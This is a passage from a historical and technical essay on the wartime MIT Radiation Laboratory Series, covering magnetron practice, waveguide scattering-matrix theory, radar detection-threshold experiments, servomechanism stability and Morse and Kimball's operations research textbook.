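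Rieke also records a mistaken argument that stabilising a magnetron would make it more likely to misfire. The reasoning was that a stabilised magnetron stores more energy, so its oscillations should build up more slowly, and a magnetron that starts too slowly misfires. But experimenters trying to produce very strong fields in a cavity had, in effect, stabilised a magnetron by a factor of about 60, and it showed no unusual tendency to misfire. Oscillations grew at something like the normal rate in the magnetron while the cavity filled more slowly. Rieke attributes the error to considering too narrow a range of frequencies, since a sudden start contains many.

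Feldmeier included failures that show the limits of hobbing, in which a hardened steel tool is driven into copper to form all the cavities at once. He thought the force needed was extremely difficult to calculate, so he printed a table of results instead. Hobbing a block with 38 copper fins, each 0.017 inches thick, took 35,000 pounds of force when the copper was cold. Another block of almost the same diameter, with fins 0.014 inches thick, could not be made cold, so its builders had to heat the copper. He also printed a photograph of blocks whose fins had dragged out of shape, and blamed the distortion on softening the copper beforehand.

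The book mostly leaves out the history of abandoned designs. According to its introduction to "Practice", the first model of a new magnetron rarely, if ever, met all its requirements, and every new design took a large number of experimental tubes. The catalogue at the end, however, covers only designs that had proved successful. It gives their dimensions without describing the series of tubes that led to them or the reasons for abandoning rival designs.

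The other volumes probably have the same bias. Some of the chapter headings that Knight gives for the first twenty concern ways devices fail, such as "Burnout" in *Crystal Rectifiers*, but none mentions an abandoned project. The Series treats the disappointing range of the 1.25-centimetre radar sets, for instance, as physics, in a chapter on how the atmosphere absorbs microwaves. The volumes were planned around components, so they had an obvious place for failures that revealed a general limit but not for poor decisions about which set to build. OSRD's restricted reports may contain more about such decisions.

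### Missing work, names and history

The editors also left out successful work, although the series ran to 15,476 pages by Henney's count. DuBridge wrote that component development fills most of the volumes and that the editors still omitted much of it for lack of space, but he did not say what they left out.

George Collins tells readers in his first chapter that editorial policy did not allow him to say who had originated an idea or invention. The policy fits the government's worry about its patents, but Collins also had a practical difficulty. The wartime laboratories had exchanged information so freely that he often could not separate the work of Bell or Raytheon from that of MIT and Columbia. He still refers to other laboratories where he can, and *Propagation of Short Radio Waves* even has a separate index of names. Henney's decision to remove names from the master index therefore made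 it harder to find the credit that some authors had managed to give. Henney was working for readers with a technical problem, so he put every kind of antenna under "antenna" and removed passing mentions of particular tubes.

Guerlac's history of the laboratory covered the people and decisions, but it stayed unpublished for four decades. In *Detecting Radar's Development*, a review of the book, the radar engineer Merrill Skolnik reports that plans to publish it after the war were stopped because some inventors feared for their patent rights. Such an objection could explain why DuBridge knew of no way to publish it. The history existed as loose pages in a few libraries until Tomash and the American Institute of Physics published it in 1987, in two volumes totaling 1,255 pages. In 1953, the most complete published account DuBridge could recommend was one chapter of *Scientists against Time*,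 James Phinney Baxter's popular history of OSRD.

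## Turning waveguide parts into circuit theory

*Microwave Magnetrons* records workshop skill mainly as materials, warning signs and schedules that had worked. Two other volumes turned the craft of designing waveguide parts into theory. A waveguide is a hollow metal pipe, usually rectangular, that carries microwaves between the magnetron, the antenna and the receiver. In a radar set it has bends, junctions, partitions with holes in them and screws that project through the wall, and at first engineers designed these parts largely by trial and error. *Principles of Microwave Circuits* (Montgomery, Dicke and Purcell, 1948) set out a general method for calculating how such parts behave when joined together. *Waveguide Handbook* (Marcuvitz, 1951) supplied the numbers for particular parts.

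### Why ordinary circuit theory failed

At low frequencies, an engineer can describe a coil by two numbers, its inductance and its resistance, and ignore the complicated magnetic field around it. The numbers for connected parts combine by simple rules. This depends on voltage and current having definite values at the coil's terminals.

Voltage and current do not have single, definite values in a waveguide. The voltage between two points is the electric field added up along a path from one to the other. At low frequencies every path gives practically the same total, but in a pipe about as wide as the wavelength, different paths give different totals. Purcell, who wrote the introduction to the volume, explained that a better voltmeter would not help because its wire would have to reach across the pipe, and a wire that long carries different currents at different points. The waveguide's own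 current spreads over the inside of the walls and varies from place to place.

Engineers could in principle have solved Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields, for each part. Purcell thought this hopelessly difficult for all but the simplest shapes, and changing a part would usually have created a new problem to solve. Without another method, he wrote, engineers would probably have had a "meager collection of completely solved special cases" and many devices designed by trial and error.

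The theory was instead based on what people could measure. In a waveguide, an engineer can measure wavelength and power accurately and compare the field strength at two places. Purcell remarked that the watt was about the only electrical unit of direct importance. The theory also did not describe the field inside each part. It treated a part as a closed metal box with waveguides leading out of it, and described only what came out of each guide when a wave went in.

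### Replacing an obstacle with a circuit

A wave can travel down a pipe in various patterns, or modes, but each mode needs a pipe of a certain minimum width. Designers choose the width so that only one mode can travel, such as 0.9 inches (2.29 cm) inside for a wavelength of 3.2 cm. An obstacle in a guide of this size creates other modes, but they die away. The next mode fades to about a third of its strength every half-centimetre. So a short distance from the obstacle, only three waves matter: the incident wave, of amplitude A, a reflected wave, of amplitude B, and a transmitted wave. The amplitudes are complex numbers, which give each wave's size and its phase, or timing.

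The incident and reflected waves reinforce each other at some points and partly cancel at others. An engineer finds these points by sliding a small probe along a slot in the guide. The largest field is proportional to |A| + |B| and the smallest to |A| − |B|. Their ratio is the standing-wave ratio, r, and it gives the size of the reflection coefficient Γ = B/A:

|Γ| = (r − 1)/(r + 1)

If the probe measures a ratio of 2, then |Γ| = 1/3. The reflected wave has a third of the incident amplitude and, since power is proportional to the square of amplitude, a ninth of the power. If the obstacle absorbs nothing, the other eight-ninths continues down the guide.

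The next step is to replace the obstacle with a small circuit that would cause the same reflection. A thick obstacle or a bend generally needs a network of three elements, but a thin partition needs only one, connected across the line. Its value is its susceptance, b, measured relative to the guide. A positive b means that the partition behaves like a capacitor, and a negative b that it behaves like an inductor. If a perfect absorber follows the partition, the reflection coefficient is

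Γ = −jb/(2 + jb),

where j is the square root of −1 and stands for a shift of a quarter of a cycle. Setting |Γ| = 1/3 gives b² = 1/2, so b is either +0.71 or −0.71. The position of the smallest field settles the sign. The first minimum comes about a tenth of a wavelength in front of a capacitive partition and four-tenths in front of an inductive one. (The wavelength here is the one inside the guide, which is 4.48 cm in this example.) The minima repeat every half-wavelength, so the engineer can measure one farther away, where the other modes have died out.

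The reflection coefficient contains the same information as the circuit, but engineers used the circuit because its values are much easier to combine. The susceptances of two thin partitions add if the partitions are at the same place or half a wavelength apart, whereas their reflection coefficients, α and β, combine into (α + β + 2αβ)/(1 − αβ). Suppose each partition alone reflects a ninth of the power. If both have a susceptance of +0.71, the sum is 1.41 and together they reflect a third of the power. If one has +0.71 and the other −0.71, the sum is zero and they reflect nothing. An engineer could find the second arrangement by trial and error with a file and a probe, but the circuit makes it possible to calculate, with simple arithmetic, what to add to cancel an unwanted reflection.

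Voltage still had no unique meaning in a waveguide. Carol Montgomery therefore defined "voltage" as a number proportional to the electric field across the guide, and "current" as one proportional to the magnetic field. The two scales are arbitrary, except that the product of voltage and current has to give the right power. Changing the scales multiplies every impedance in the guide by the same factor, so the ratios between impedances stay the same, and the calculations need only those ratios.

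### The scattering matrix

For a part with several openings, or arms, Robert Dicke described everything in terms of waves. Let aₙ be the amplitude of the wave entering by arm n and bₙ the amplitude of the wave leaving by it, on a scale where |aₙ|² measures power. If the part is linear, so that doubling the waves going in doubles the waves coming out, then

bₘ = Sₘ₁a₁ + Sₘ₂a₂ + … + SₘNaN

for each arm m of a part with N arms. The table of numbers Sₘₙ is the scattering matrix. Sₘₙ is the amplitude that leaves by arm m when a wave of unit amplitude enters by arm n alone, and Sₙₙ is the reflection coefficient at arm n. An arm is matched if its reflection coefficient is zero. Engineers still learn the subject this way: Caspers (2012), in *RF engineering basic concepts*, lecture notes from the particle physics laboratory CERN, starts from waves and the same matrix.

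Two physical facts restrict the matrix before anyone has measured or calculated a single entry.

Most waveguide parts lose so little power that designers can ignore the loss and set the output power equal to the input power. If a unit wave enters by arm n alone, the squared magnitudes in column n, |S₁ₙ|², |S₂ₙ|² and so on, must then add up to 1. If waves enter by two arms, n and k, the input power does not depend on their relative timing, so the output power cannot either. This requires the sum of Sₘₙ*Sₘₖ over all arms m to be zero, where the star means that the sign of j is reversed. A matrix that satisfies both conditions is called unitary.

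The other fact is reciprocity. Dicke took any two sets of waves in the same part, with voltages and currents V, I and V′, I′, and showed from Maxwell's equations that the sum of VₙI′ₙ − V′ₙIₙ over all the arms is zero. On a suitable scale, Vₙ = aₙ + bₙ and Iₙ = aₙ − bₙ. Substituting these, and cancelling, leaves

Σ bₙa′ₙ = Σ aₙb′ₙ.

Now let the first set be a unit wave entering by arm k alone and the second a unit wave entering by arm m alone. The left side is then Sₘₖ and the right side is Sₖₘ, so the two are equal and the matrix is symmetric. The same fraction of a wave passes from arm 3 to arm 1 as from arm 1 to arm 3. (This assumes ordinary materials. It fails in some magnetised ones.)

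### A junction nobody can build

Engineers often need to join three waveguides and want a junction that reflects nothing, whichever arm the wave enters. Montgomery and Dicke proved that no lossless, reciprocal three-arm junction can do this.

If all three arms were matched, the diagonal entries would be zero, and by reciprocity the columns of the matrix would be (0, S₁₂, S₁₃), (S₁₂, 0, S₂₃) and (S₁₃, S₂₃, 0). Because the matrix is unitary, its columns are orthogonal and the squared magnitudes in each column add up to 1. Orthogonality of the first two columns gives S₁₃*S₂₃ = 0, so S₁₃ or S₂₃ is zero. If S₁₃ is zero, the first column gives |S₁₂|² = 1 and the third gives |S₂₃|² = 1, so the squared magnitudes in the second column add up to 2, which is a contradiction. If S₂₃ is zero, the same contradiction appears in the first column.

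At long wavelengths, a T-junction of three equal guides, with the side arm joined to the broad face, has a scattering matrix with 1/3 in each diagonal place and −2/3 everywhere else. A wave entering by any arm sends four-ninths of its power into each of the other two and reflects one-ninth, which gives a standing-wave ratio of 2. An engineer can add screws and partitions to remove the reflection at one arm, but no adjustment will remove it at all three. Purcell wrote that one of the main uses of general theorems is to keep people from "vain efforts" to make a circuit do what it cannot. By trial and error alone, a workshop could have spent months on different junction shapes without learning whether the next one might work.

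### The magic tee

With four arms a complete match is possible. The best-known example is the magic tee. Arms 1 and 2 lie in a straight line. Arm 3 joins them on the broad face of the guide and arm 4 on the narrow side. In its ideal form, the scattering matrix is:

| | In by arm 1 | In by arm 2 | In by arm 3 | In by arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out by arm 1 | 0 | 0 | j/√2 | j/√2 |
| Out by arm 2 | 0 | 0 | −j/√2 | j/√2 |
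| Out by arm 3 | j/√2 | −j/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| Out by arm 4 | j/√2 | j/√2 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric, and the squares of the entries in each column add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Multiplying the first two columns entry by entry and adding the products gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, as a unitary matrix requires, and the same is true of the last two columns.

One watt entering arm 4 comes out as half a watt from each of arms 1 and 2, with the two waves in step. One watt entering arm 3 also divides equally, but the two waves are exactly out of step. If waves enter arms 1 and 2 together, arm 4 delivers their sum and arm 3 their difference. If those waves are in step and have amplitudes of 3 and 1, or powers of 9 watts and 1 watt, arm 4 gives (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 watts and arm 3 gives (3 − 1)²/2 = 2 watts, so all 10 watts come out.

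An engineer can use this to compare two parts. The engineer connects the part under test to arm 1, a perfect absorber to arm 2 and a detector to arm 3, then sends power in through arm 4. If the part reflects no power, none reaches the detector. A part with a standing-wave ratio of 2 sends about 2.8 per cent of the power to the detector. Montgomery and colleagues also list uses in mixers, which combine an incoming signal with a local one, and in duplexers, which let a radar transmit and receive through one antenna.

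A junction of four pipes must be adjusted before it has this matrix. Its symmetry ensures only that arms 3 and 4 do not feed each other and that each divides its power equally between arms 1 and 2. Waves entering by arm 3 or arm 4 still partly reflect until the builder cancels the reflections with a post and a partition, placed so as to keep the symmetry. Arms 3 and 4 then each send half their power to arm 1, so by reciprocity arm 1 sends half its power to each of them. The squares in arm 1's column therefore add up to 1, which leaves no power to reflect or to pass to arm 2. The same argument applies to arm 2, so the builder knows before starting that only arms 3 and 4 need adjustment.

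### From Schwinger's calculations to a designer's tables

The circuit method shows how parts combine once their values are known. A laboratory could measure these values one part at a time, but designers wanted them before the parts were made. Calculating them meant solving the field problems that Purcell had called hopelessly difficult.

Julian Schwinger, a theoretical physicist in his twenties, had the leading role in this work at the Rad Lab between 1942 and 1946. For a thin partition, the susceptance depends only on the difference between the electric and magnetic energy stored nearby, so he did not need to find the whole field. Schwinger expressed such problems as integral equations in which the unknown is the field in the opening. He could then use variational methods, which put a reasonable guess at that field into a formula for the susceptance. The error in the answer is proportional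 to the square of the error in the guess, so a guess that is 10 per cent out typically gives a susceptance only about 1 per cent out.

Nathan Marcuvitz, an electrical engineer, ran the group that measured the same parts. He and Schwinger shared a rented house for a year. Schwinger worked at night and slept during the day, so Marcuvitz woke him for dinner at half past seven in the evening, and they often discussed their problems until midnight. Marcuvitz showed the theorists how to express their solutions as circuit values and compared their results with measurements. David Saxon, another physicist, wrote up notes on Schwinger's lectures in February 1945, and Montgomery and colleagues cite them for the theory of partitions.

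The *Waveguide Handbook* has entries for partitions, posts, corners, changes of width, T-junctions and many other structures, sorted by how many waveguides meet at each. An entry usually gives both formulas and graphs. The formulas were often awkward to evaluate, so Marcuvitz took care to make the graphs accurate. Several assistants did most of the arithmetic. He admitted that the length of an entry often had no relation to the work behind it. He wrote most of the book at the Polytechnic Institute of Brooklyn after the Rad Lab had closed, and dated his preface September 1950.

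A designer could use the results without knowing how Schwinger had obtained them. Consider a thin metal sheet across the guide with a full-height gap of width d in the middle. If a is the width of the guide and λg the wavelength inside it, then, apart from a small correction, the susceptance is

b = −(λg/a) cot²(πd/2a).

In the 2.29 cm guide at a wavelength of 3.2 cm, λg/a is 1.96. To cancel a capacitive obstacle of +0.71, a designer needs b = −0.71, and solving the equation for d gives a gap of 1.5 cm. The calculation takes a few minutes with trigonometric tables. Marcuvitz explains in his preface that the values of the parts come from field theory and the rest is mostly algebra.

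### Galison's account of the exchange

The historian Peter Galison made this collaboration one of the main examples in *Image and Logic* (1997). He calls the place where two such groups meet a "trading zone". Physicists and radio engineers had different training and different ideas of what counted as an explanation, but they could agree on how to use an equivalent circuit without agreeing on what it meant. Galison compares the result to a pidgin, a simplified language that develops between peoples who trade with each other. In his account, the physicists had to give up describing the field everywhere and learn to produce the few numbers engineers could use. He thinks the habit lasted. Schwinger, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for quantum electrodynamics, said in a 1980 lecture that the waveguide work had taught him to separate what an experiment can probe from inner details it cannot. He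 said this outlook had led to his work on renormalisation.

The volumes contain some evidence for Galison's view. A thin wire stretched across a waveguide has nearly the same inductance as a wire in free space if one chooses a particular value for the guide's impedance. Montgomery reports that this strengthened some people's belief that the value was the most reasonable, but he insists that any choice is arbitrary and that other choices suit other problems. Both sides could still calculate the same reflections.

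Galison's two groups are less distinct in the books than his comparison with trading peoples suggests. Montgomery, Dicke and Purcell, who wrote the textbook of circuit theory, *Principles of Microwave Circuits*, were all physicists. The language was also more than a rough compromise by the time they printed it. Marcuvitz describes the theory as rigorous and general, with ordinary circuit theory as a special case. Galison allows for this, since a pidgin can grow into a creole, a full language that people learn from childhood. A student who began with that textbook would have learned the mixture as a single subject.

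### What the theory left to skill

The formula for the gap assumes an infinitely thin sheet. When Montgomery wrote, nobody had worked out a theoretical correction for thickness, but engineers had found by experience that subtracting the metal's thickness from the gap's width was fairly accurate. For a sheet 1 mm thick with a gap of 1.5 cm, this correction changes the susceptance from −0.71 to about −0.95 and the reflected power from 11 per cent to over 18 per cent. To get the intended −0.71, the designer would need to make the gap 1.6 cm wide.

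The tuning screw was the most common means of adjustment in low-power equipment and one of the least understood. Montgomery says there was no adequate theory of it, and gives measurements for one screw in one guide at one wavelength. As the screw goes in, it acts as an increasingly large capacitor. At about three-quarters of the guide's height it resonates and blocks the wave, and beyond that it acts as an inductor. Near resonance its behaviour seemed to depend critically on its dimensions and on the frequency, but he had no data on the effect of frequency. The screw also has to make good electrical contact with the wall, which no circuit diagram shows. Engineers therefore still had to set the screw by turning it while watching a meter.

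Even where the theory was complete, someone had to choose a circuit, because many different networks reproduce the behaviour of the same junction exactly. Montgomery and Dicke found it difficult to say what makes one more suitable than another. They suggest looking for a network that makes the calculation easy, has its terminals near a recognisable feature of the junction, or has elements that change with frequency as real coils and capacitors do. These preferences can conflict, and Montgomery and Dicke leave the choice to be made case by case.

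The formulas let a designer work out how accurately a machinist has to cut. In the example, a gap a tenth of a millimetre too wide reduces the susceptance by about 3 per cent. The formulas don't explain how to achieve that accuracy or how to solder the sheet in place without bending it. Readers had to look for that in the next volume, *Microwave Transmission Circuits*, which has a 29-page chapter on materials and construction, according to Knight.

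High power was also a problem because it could make the air in the guide break down and spark. Below that point, the circuit values, which are ratios, stay the same whether the guide carries a milliwatt or a megawatt. Two metal edges facing each other across the height of the guide form a capacitive element whose susceptance theory predicts well. But the gap between them greatly reduces the power the guide can carry without sparking, so engineers seldom used such elements in high-power equipment.

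## Turning operators' and designers' judgement into measured rules

Waveguide theory dealt with metal parts whose behaviour an engineer could measure with a probe, but two other volumes of the Series dealt with tasks that people did by judgement. A radar operator had to decide whether a flicker on the screen was an echo or only noise. An engineer had to decide how hard a motor should drive an antenna to make it follow an aircraft without swinging back and forth past it. The Rad Lab's physicists measured how well operators could see echoes and plotted the results as curves. They also worked out a method of calculation for the engineer, though it left several decisions open.

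### The radar equation

The radar equation relates the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft to the weakest echo its operator can see. According to Knight, Purcell wrote a 45-page chapter on the equation for the first volume, *Radar System Engineering*.

Suppose that the transmitter has a power P and that the antenna strengthens it in the direction of the beam by a factor G, called the gain. At a distance R, the power crossing each square metre is PG/4πR². The aircraft scatters some of this. Engineers describe its size by σ, the area that would account for the echo if the aircraft scattered equally in all directions. The echo spreads out in its turn, which brings in a second factor of 4πR², and the antenna collects it over an effective area of Gλ²/4π, where λ is the wavelength. The power received is therefore

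S = PG²λ²σ / ((4π)³R⁴).

If S₀ is the weakest echo the operator can detect, the greatest range R₀ follows from

R₀⁴ = PG²λ²σ / ((4π)³S₀).

Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten multiplies R₀⁴ by 10 and R₀ by about 1.8. A radar that could detect an aircraft at 50 kilometres could then detect it at 89. The designer would need ten times the transmitter power to get the same improvement.

In this form, the equation assumes that the waves travel through empty space and that σ is constant. In practice, reflections from the sea can strengthen or weaken an echo, and the echo from an aircraft fluctuates continually. Engineers could measure the power, gain and wavelength with instruments, but S₀ depended on the operator watching the screen.

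### Measuring what an operator could see

Investigators apparently began by asking several observers for the weakest signal they could detect and averaging the answers. Lawson and Uhlenbeck (1950), in *Threshold Signals*, report that the answers differed by such large factors that the averages were almost worthless. The same person's answer also changed from day to day with the focus of the screen, the brightness of the trace and the observer's state of mind.

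James Lawson and his co-workers therefore stopped asking observers what they could see and tested them instead. They used an A-scope, a display on which a spot sweeps across the tube and jumps upwards when the receiver picks something up. The position of the jump along the line gives the range. Noise in the receiver makes the whole line jagged. They added a weak artificial echo at one of six known positions and moved it at random every few seconds. Each time, the observer had to name the most likely position, even if all six looked alike. Properly trained observers all got practically the same results.

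The experimenters repeated this at different strengths and plotted the fraction of right answers against signal strength. Lawson and Uhlenbeck call the plot a betting curve. Someone who sees nothing will still be right one time in six, so the experimenters corrected for lucky guesses. If W is the fraction of right answers, the corrected score is (6W − 1)/5, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect answers. They defined the threshold as the signal power that gives a corrected score of 90 per cent, or about 92 right answers in 100. They chose 90 per cent because observers did not yet feel they could see the signal at the 50 per cent point, and the 100 per cent point was too hard to locate.

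Each point on a typical curve took 20 guesses, and a whole curve took about 100. This fixed the threshold to within about one decibel, which is a factor of 1.26 in power. By the radar equation, an error of that size changes the range by about 6 per cent.

The volume includes 31 photographs of the screen, with signals ranging from four times the noise power to about a third of it. Readers can practise the skill a little by guessing the signals' positions, checking the printed answers and drawing their own betting curve. A signal weaker than the noise can still be visible because many sweeps overlap on the screen, and the echo lifts the line at the same place each time while the noise varies. Given unlimited time, an observer could average the noise away and detect any signal, so a threshold is meaningful only for a stated number of observations or a stated time.

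### The effects of bandwidth and pulses

About twenty properties of the signal, the receiver and the display might have affected the threshold. Testing five values of each in every combination, with 100 guesses per combination, would have taken about 10¹⁶ guesses. Lawson and Uhlenbeck used a scaling argument to reduce the number of combinations. If an engineer doubles the pulse length, halves the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the receiver amplifies), halves the sweep speed and adjusts the amplification and brightness to match, the picture on the screen looks the same. The bandwidth B and the pulse length τ therefore affect the threshold only through their product, Bτ, and results from experiments with one-microsecond pulses also apply to other lengths.

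Noise power is proportional to the receiver's bandwidth B, so making the bandwidth larger than the pulse needs raises the threshold roughly in proportion to B. If the bandwidth is too small, a pulse of length τ does not have time to build up in the receiver. Its peak power then falls as (Bτ)², faster than the noise does, so the threshold rises as 1/B. The observers' threshold was lowest when Bτ was about 1.2, which means a bandwidth of 1.2 megahertz for a one-microsecond pulse. The theoretical best value was about 0.7, but the curve was so flat near its minimum that the difference probably did not matter.

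In the volume's calculations for a square pulse, raising Bτ from 1 to 5 makes the threshold 4.4 times as high and reduces the range by 31 per cent. A large bandwidth did less harm in the experiments, because observers' eyes filtered out the finest noise, apparently by averaging over about 0.9 millimetres of the screen. Once Lawson and Uhlenbeck had allowed for this, theory and measurement agreed satisfactorily.

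The number of pulses also matters. With N pulses, the observer in effect averages N readings at each position. A weak echo raises the average by an amount proportional to its power, while the random variation in the average falls as 1/√N. The threshold should therefore also fall as 1/√N, and it very nearly did when the experimenters changed the number of pulses per second. Ten times as many pulses lower the threshold by a factor of 3.2 and increase the range by a third. A designer would need 100 times as many pulses to lower the threshold tenfold and so gain the factor of 1.8 in range.

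### Limits of the threshold curves

Observers did part of the averaging in memory. Looking longer lowered the threshold for up to about ten seconds, but hardly at all after that. Training seemed mainly to lengthen this memory. Untrained observers could do much better with a screen whose glow lasted several seconds, but trained observers gained only about 2 decibels from it, presumably because they were already doing most of the averaging themselves. A longer-lasting phosphor might therefore partly make up for a lack of training.

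The square-root rule has another limit. Once a signal was weaker than about a tenth of the noise power, observers had trouble seeing the slight difference in brightness it made, and additional pulses helped much less.

In one experiment, observers did about 5 decibels better than theory predicted. The display combined the outputs of two receivers, one much noisier than the other, and the signal came through the quieter one. The echo lifted all of the noisier receiver's noise off the baseline, leaving a small gap underneath. Observers were spotting this gap, which the volume calls the "mouse under the rug", whereas the theory assumed that they judged the average height of the trace. The experimenters found this trick because they had a prediction to compare with the observers' results.

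The task was also easier than an operator's real job. Observers knew the six positions and roughly when to look, and their thresholds rose when the experimenters added positions or made them wait longer for the signal. A search radar with a map-like display can have more than a million possible positions. A real operator also has to decide whether to report an echo, and that decision depends on the cost of a mistake, recent false alarms and how alert the operator is. Lawson and Uhlenbeck thought these factors extremely important in service but deliberately left them out because they wanted to compare equipment rather than study people. The Navy's analysts had to assume how many blips an operator needed to recognise a Schnorchel, and they could not have taken that number directly from a betting curve.

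### Feedback in a tracking antenna

*Theory of Servomechanisms* (James, Nichols and Phillips, 1947) is about servos, machines that compare their output with their input and use the difference, or error, to control a motor or another source of power. Engineers use the term "feedback" for returning the output to be compared with the input. In a tracking antenna, the input is the target's direction, the output is the antenna's direction, and the motor turns the antenna to reduce the error.

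Ivan Getting, who had led the Rad Lab's work on the SCR-584 gun-aiming radar, wrote the opening chapter. He explains the main kinds of control through a person learning to drive. The learner watches the car's distance from the edge of the road, turns the wheel whenever it looks wrong, and weaves from side to side. A better driver also notices the angle between the car and the road, which shows how fast the distance is changing. Engineers call steering by this rate of change derivative control. On a long bend, the driver finds a new resting position for the wheel, which corresponds to integral control. Getting admits that real drivers do more, since they can see where the road will turn.

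Most drivers could not give this account of their own driving, just as Polanyi's cyclist could not explain how to balance. Getting's account may not make anyone a better driver, but an engineer can build each part of it into an amplifier.

### A worked example

In a simple tracking antenna, the amplifier gives the motor a voltage proportional to the error. The loop gain K is the speed at which the motor would steadily turn the antenna for each degree of error. The motor and antenna also take time to change speed, which engineers describe by a time constant T. If φ is the direction of the target and θ that of the antenna, then

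Tθ″ + θ′ + Kθ = Kφ,

where θ′ is the rate at which θ changes and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes.

If the target moves steadily at v degrees per second, the antenna can keep up only if it has an error to drive it, so it settles at v/K degrees behind. A designer would therefore like a large K. But after a disturbance, the antenna's motion is made up of terms of the form e^(pt), where

p = (−1 ± √(1 − 4KT)) / 2T.

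When 4KT is greater than 1, the square root is imaginary and the antenna oscillates. For a time constant of 0.1 seconds, three choices of gain give these results:

| Loop gain K, per second | Lag behind a target moving at 10° per second | Overshoot after a sudden change of direction | Oscillations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4° | none | none |
| 10 | 1° | 16 per cent | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.25° | 44 per cent | 3.1 |

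With a narrow beam, a lag of 4° might lose the target. A gain of 40 almost removes the lag, but the antenna swings well past the target before it settles. In both oscillating cases, the swings shrink by about 95 per cent in 0.6 seconds, because their rate of decay depends only on T.

According to this equation, the antenna always settles eventually. But Getting warns that real servos seldom have equations below fourth order, and their extra delays can make the oscillations grow.

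### The stability test and the Nichols chart

Suppose the amplifier adds its own delay, with a time constant of 0.05 seconds. An engineer could solve the new equation for one gain after another, as designers had done since the 1920s, but the test Nyquist published in 1932 is quicker. The engineer opens the loop, so that the output no longer affects the error, and puts in a steadily oscillating error. At each frequency, the output's size and timing relative to the error give a complex number, and these numbers trace a curve.

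The critical point is −1. If the curve passes through it, then at that frequency the output is as large as the error but half a cycle late. When the engineer closes the loop, subtracting this output reverses it again, so it takes the place of the original error and the oscillation continues with no input. If the curve goes round the point, the oscillation grows. (This simple form of the test assumes that no part of the loop is unstable by itself.)

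In the example, the output is half a cycle late at about 2.3 cycles per second, where it is K/30 times as large as the error. The servo is therefore unstable for any gain above 30. A gain of 40, which had only caused overshoot before, would now make the antenna swing more and more widely until the motor reached its limits or something broke.

Engineers at MIT applied this way of thinking to servos during the war. Secrecy kept their results within fairly small academic and industrial circles, and Getting thought this had harmed the war effort.

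The Nichols chart, named after Nathaniel Nichols, one of the volume's editors, shows how a servo will behave as well as whether it is stable. It plots the same information as Nyquist's curve, but with the size of the output in decibels on the vertical axis and its phase on the horizontal axis. Contours behind the curve give the response of the closed loop, so the designer can read how much the finished servo will amplify a movement at each frequency. Changing the gain slides the whole curve up or down, so the designer can try many gains without recalculating.

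With a gain of 10 in the example, the curve just reaches the contour for 1.84, which means the antenna would exaggerate a swing of about 1.3 cycles per second by 84 per cent. If the designer slides the curve down by 3.1 decibels, to a gain of 7, the exaggeration falls to 36 per cent, but the lag behind a target moving at 10° per second rises from 1° to 1.4°. The designer can easily see this trade-off on the chart but still has to decide how much lag to accept.

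### The SCR-584 as a teaching case

James and colleagues end a chapter on general design with about twelve pages on the SCR-584's tracking loop, after introducing the stability diagrams and several ways of changing a loop's response.

Getting describes how this kind of tracking works. The beam sweeps round a narrow cone 30 times a second. The echo is steady if the aircraft is on the cone's axis, but grows stronger and weaker 30 times a second if the aircraft is off the axis. The size of the variation gives the size of the error, and its timing gives the direction. Circuits turn this into separate errors in elevation (up and down) and traverse (side to side), which control the motors.

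Aircraft echoes also fade irregularly, which produces false errors. If all the fading was at five cycles per second or faster, the designer could make the servo respond very little at those frequencies, since no aircraft moves from side to side that quickly. But a servo that responds less to fast changes may fail to follow an aircraft taking evasive action.

Later chapters return to radar tracking and treat this compromise as a statistical problem. Ralph Phillips, another of the editors, and A. C. Hall of MIT had independently proposed choosing the settings that give the smallest root-mean-square error. The designer squares the error at each moment, averages the squares over the courses that aircraft are likely to fly, and takes the square root. In Getting's example, the courses consist of straight segments, and trial runs with the radar show the character of the fading. The motors and amplifier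 determine the form of the equation, and the designer calculates the best values for the settings that can still be adjusted. The last chapter uses the same criterion to choose the settings of a device that helps an operator track a target by hand.

### What the designer still had to decide

The threshold experiments replaced an operator's opinion with a measured curve. Someone who had never watched a radar screen could use the curve to choose a bandwidth or to work out how far additional pulses would extend the range. The curve did not explain how an observer recognises an echo, but the designer did not need to know that. No similar curve could have identified the best servo, because that depends on the servo's purpose. A newcomer could learn from the volume how to calculate lag, overshoot and stability for any gain, but not how much of each to accept.

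Even the root-mean-square criterion involves such a choice. Because it squares the errors, it counts a few large ones heavily. But as Getting points out, an anti-aircraft gunner would rather have one or two wild shots and the rest close than have every shot miss by a moderate distance. Getting still used the criterion, mainly because it made the mathematics manageable, and he knew of no better one that worked. Some customers' specifications were worse, giving the required response at only two frequencies and omitting stability. Some servos built to such specifications were almost useless when they had to make a large, sudden movement.

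The calculations also assume a linear machine, in which doubling the input doubles the output, but real gears have some play between their teeth. If the designer raises the gain too far, the antenna oscillates by about the amount of that play. Higher gains make it oscillate faster, which wears and sometimes damages the gears. Friction can also hold a motor still until the error has built up, and then the antenna jumps. Getting gives the example of a gun director that may have to follow targets smoothly at any speed from 0.01 to 20 degrees per second. At the lowest speeds, the engineer had to find out how the actual gears and bearings behaved.

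## Morse and Kimball's book: its sources, its method and its worked cases

The Radiation Laboratory Series covers equipment such as waveguides and amplifiers, which can be measured on a bench. The Navy's Operations Research Group studied operations such as hunting submarines, in which the enemy kept changing tactics and most of the evidence came from reports of past actions. Morse and Kimball had to explain how to get useful numbers out of such reports and how to use them.

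### Turning memoranda into a textbook

Morse and Kimball could draw on the nearly 300 studies and memoranda listed in the appendix to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945). The list starts with a preliminary report from May 1942 on searching for submarines. Several titles correspond to cases in the textbook. One study, from March 1945, was about whether Japanese aircraft were homing on submarines' radar, and another, from January 1945, compared the Navy's electric torpedo with its steam-driven ones. The group made studies more readable and bound them more sturdily only if they had long distribution lists.

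Morse and Kimball say in their preface that they collected this material, rewrote parts in the light of later knowledge, expanded others for outsiders, added chapters on procedure and organisation, and tried to "cement the mosaic" into a logical order. They named none of the people who had helped with advice and criticism, because naming a few would slight the rest. Their book opens with a definition of operations research that the National Research Council's committee on the subject credited, in almost the same words, to Charles Kittel of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Morse and Kittel were both members of that committee.

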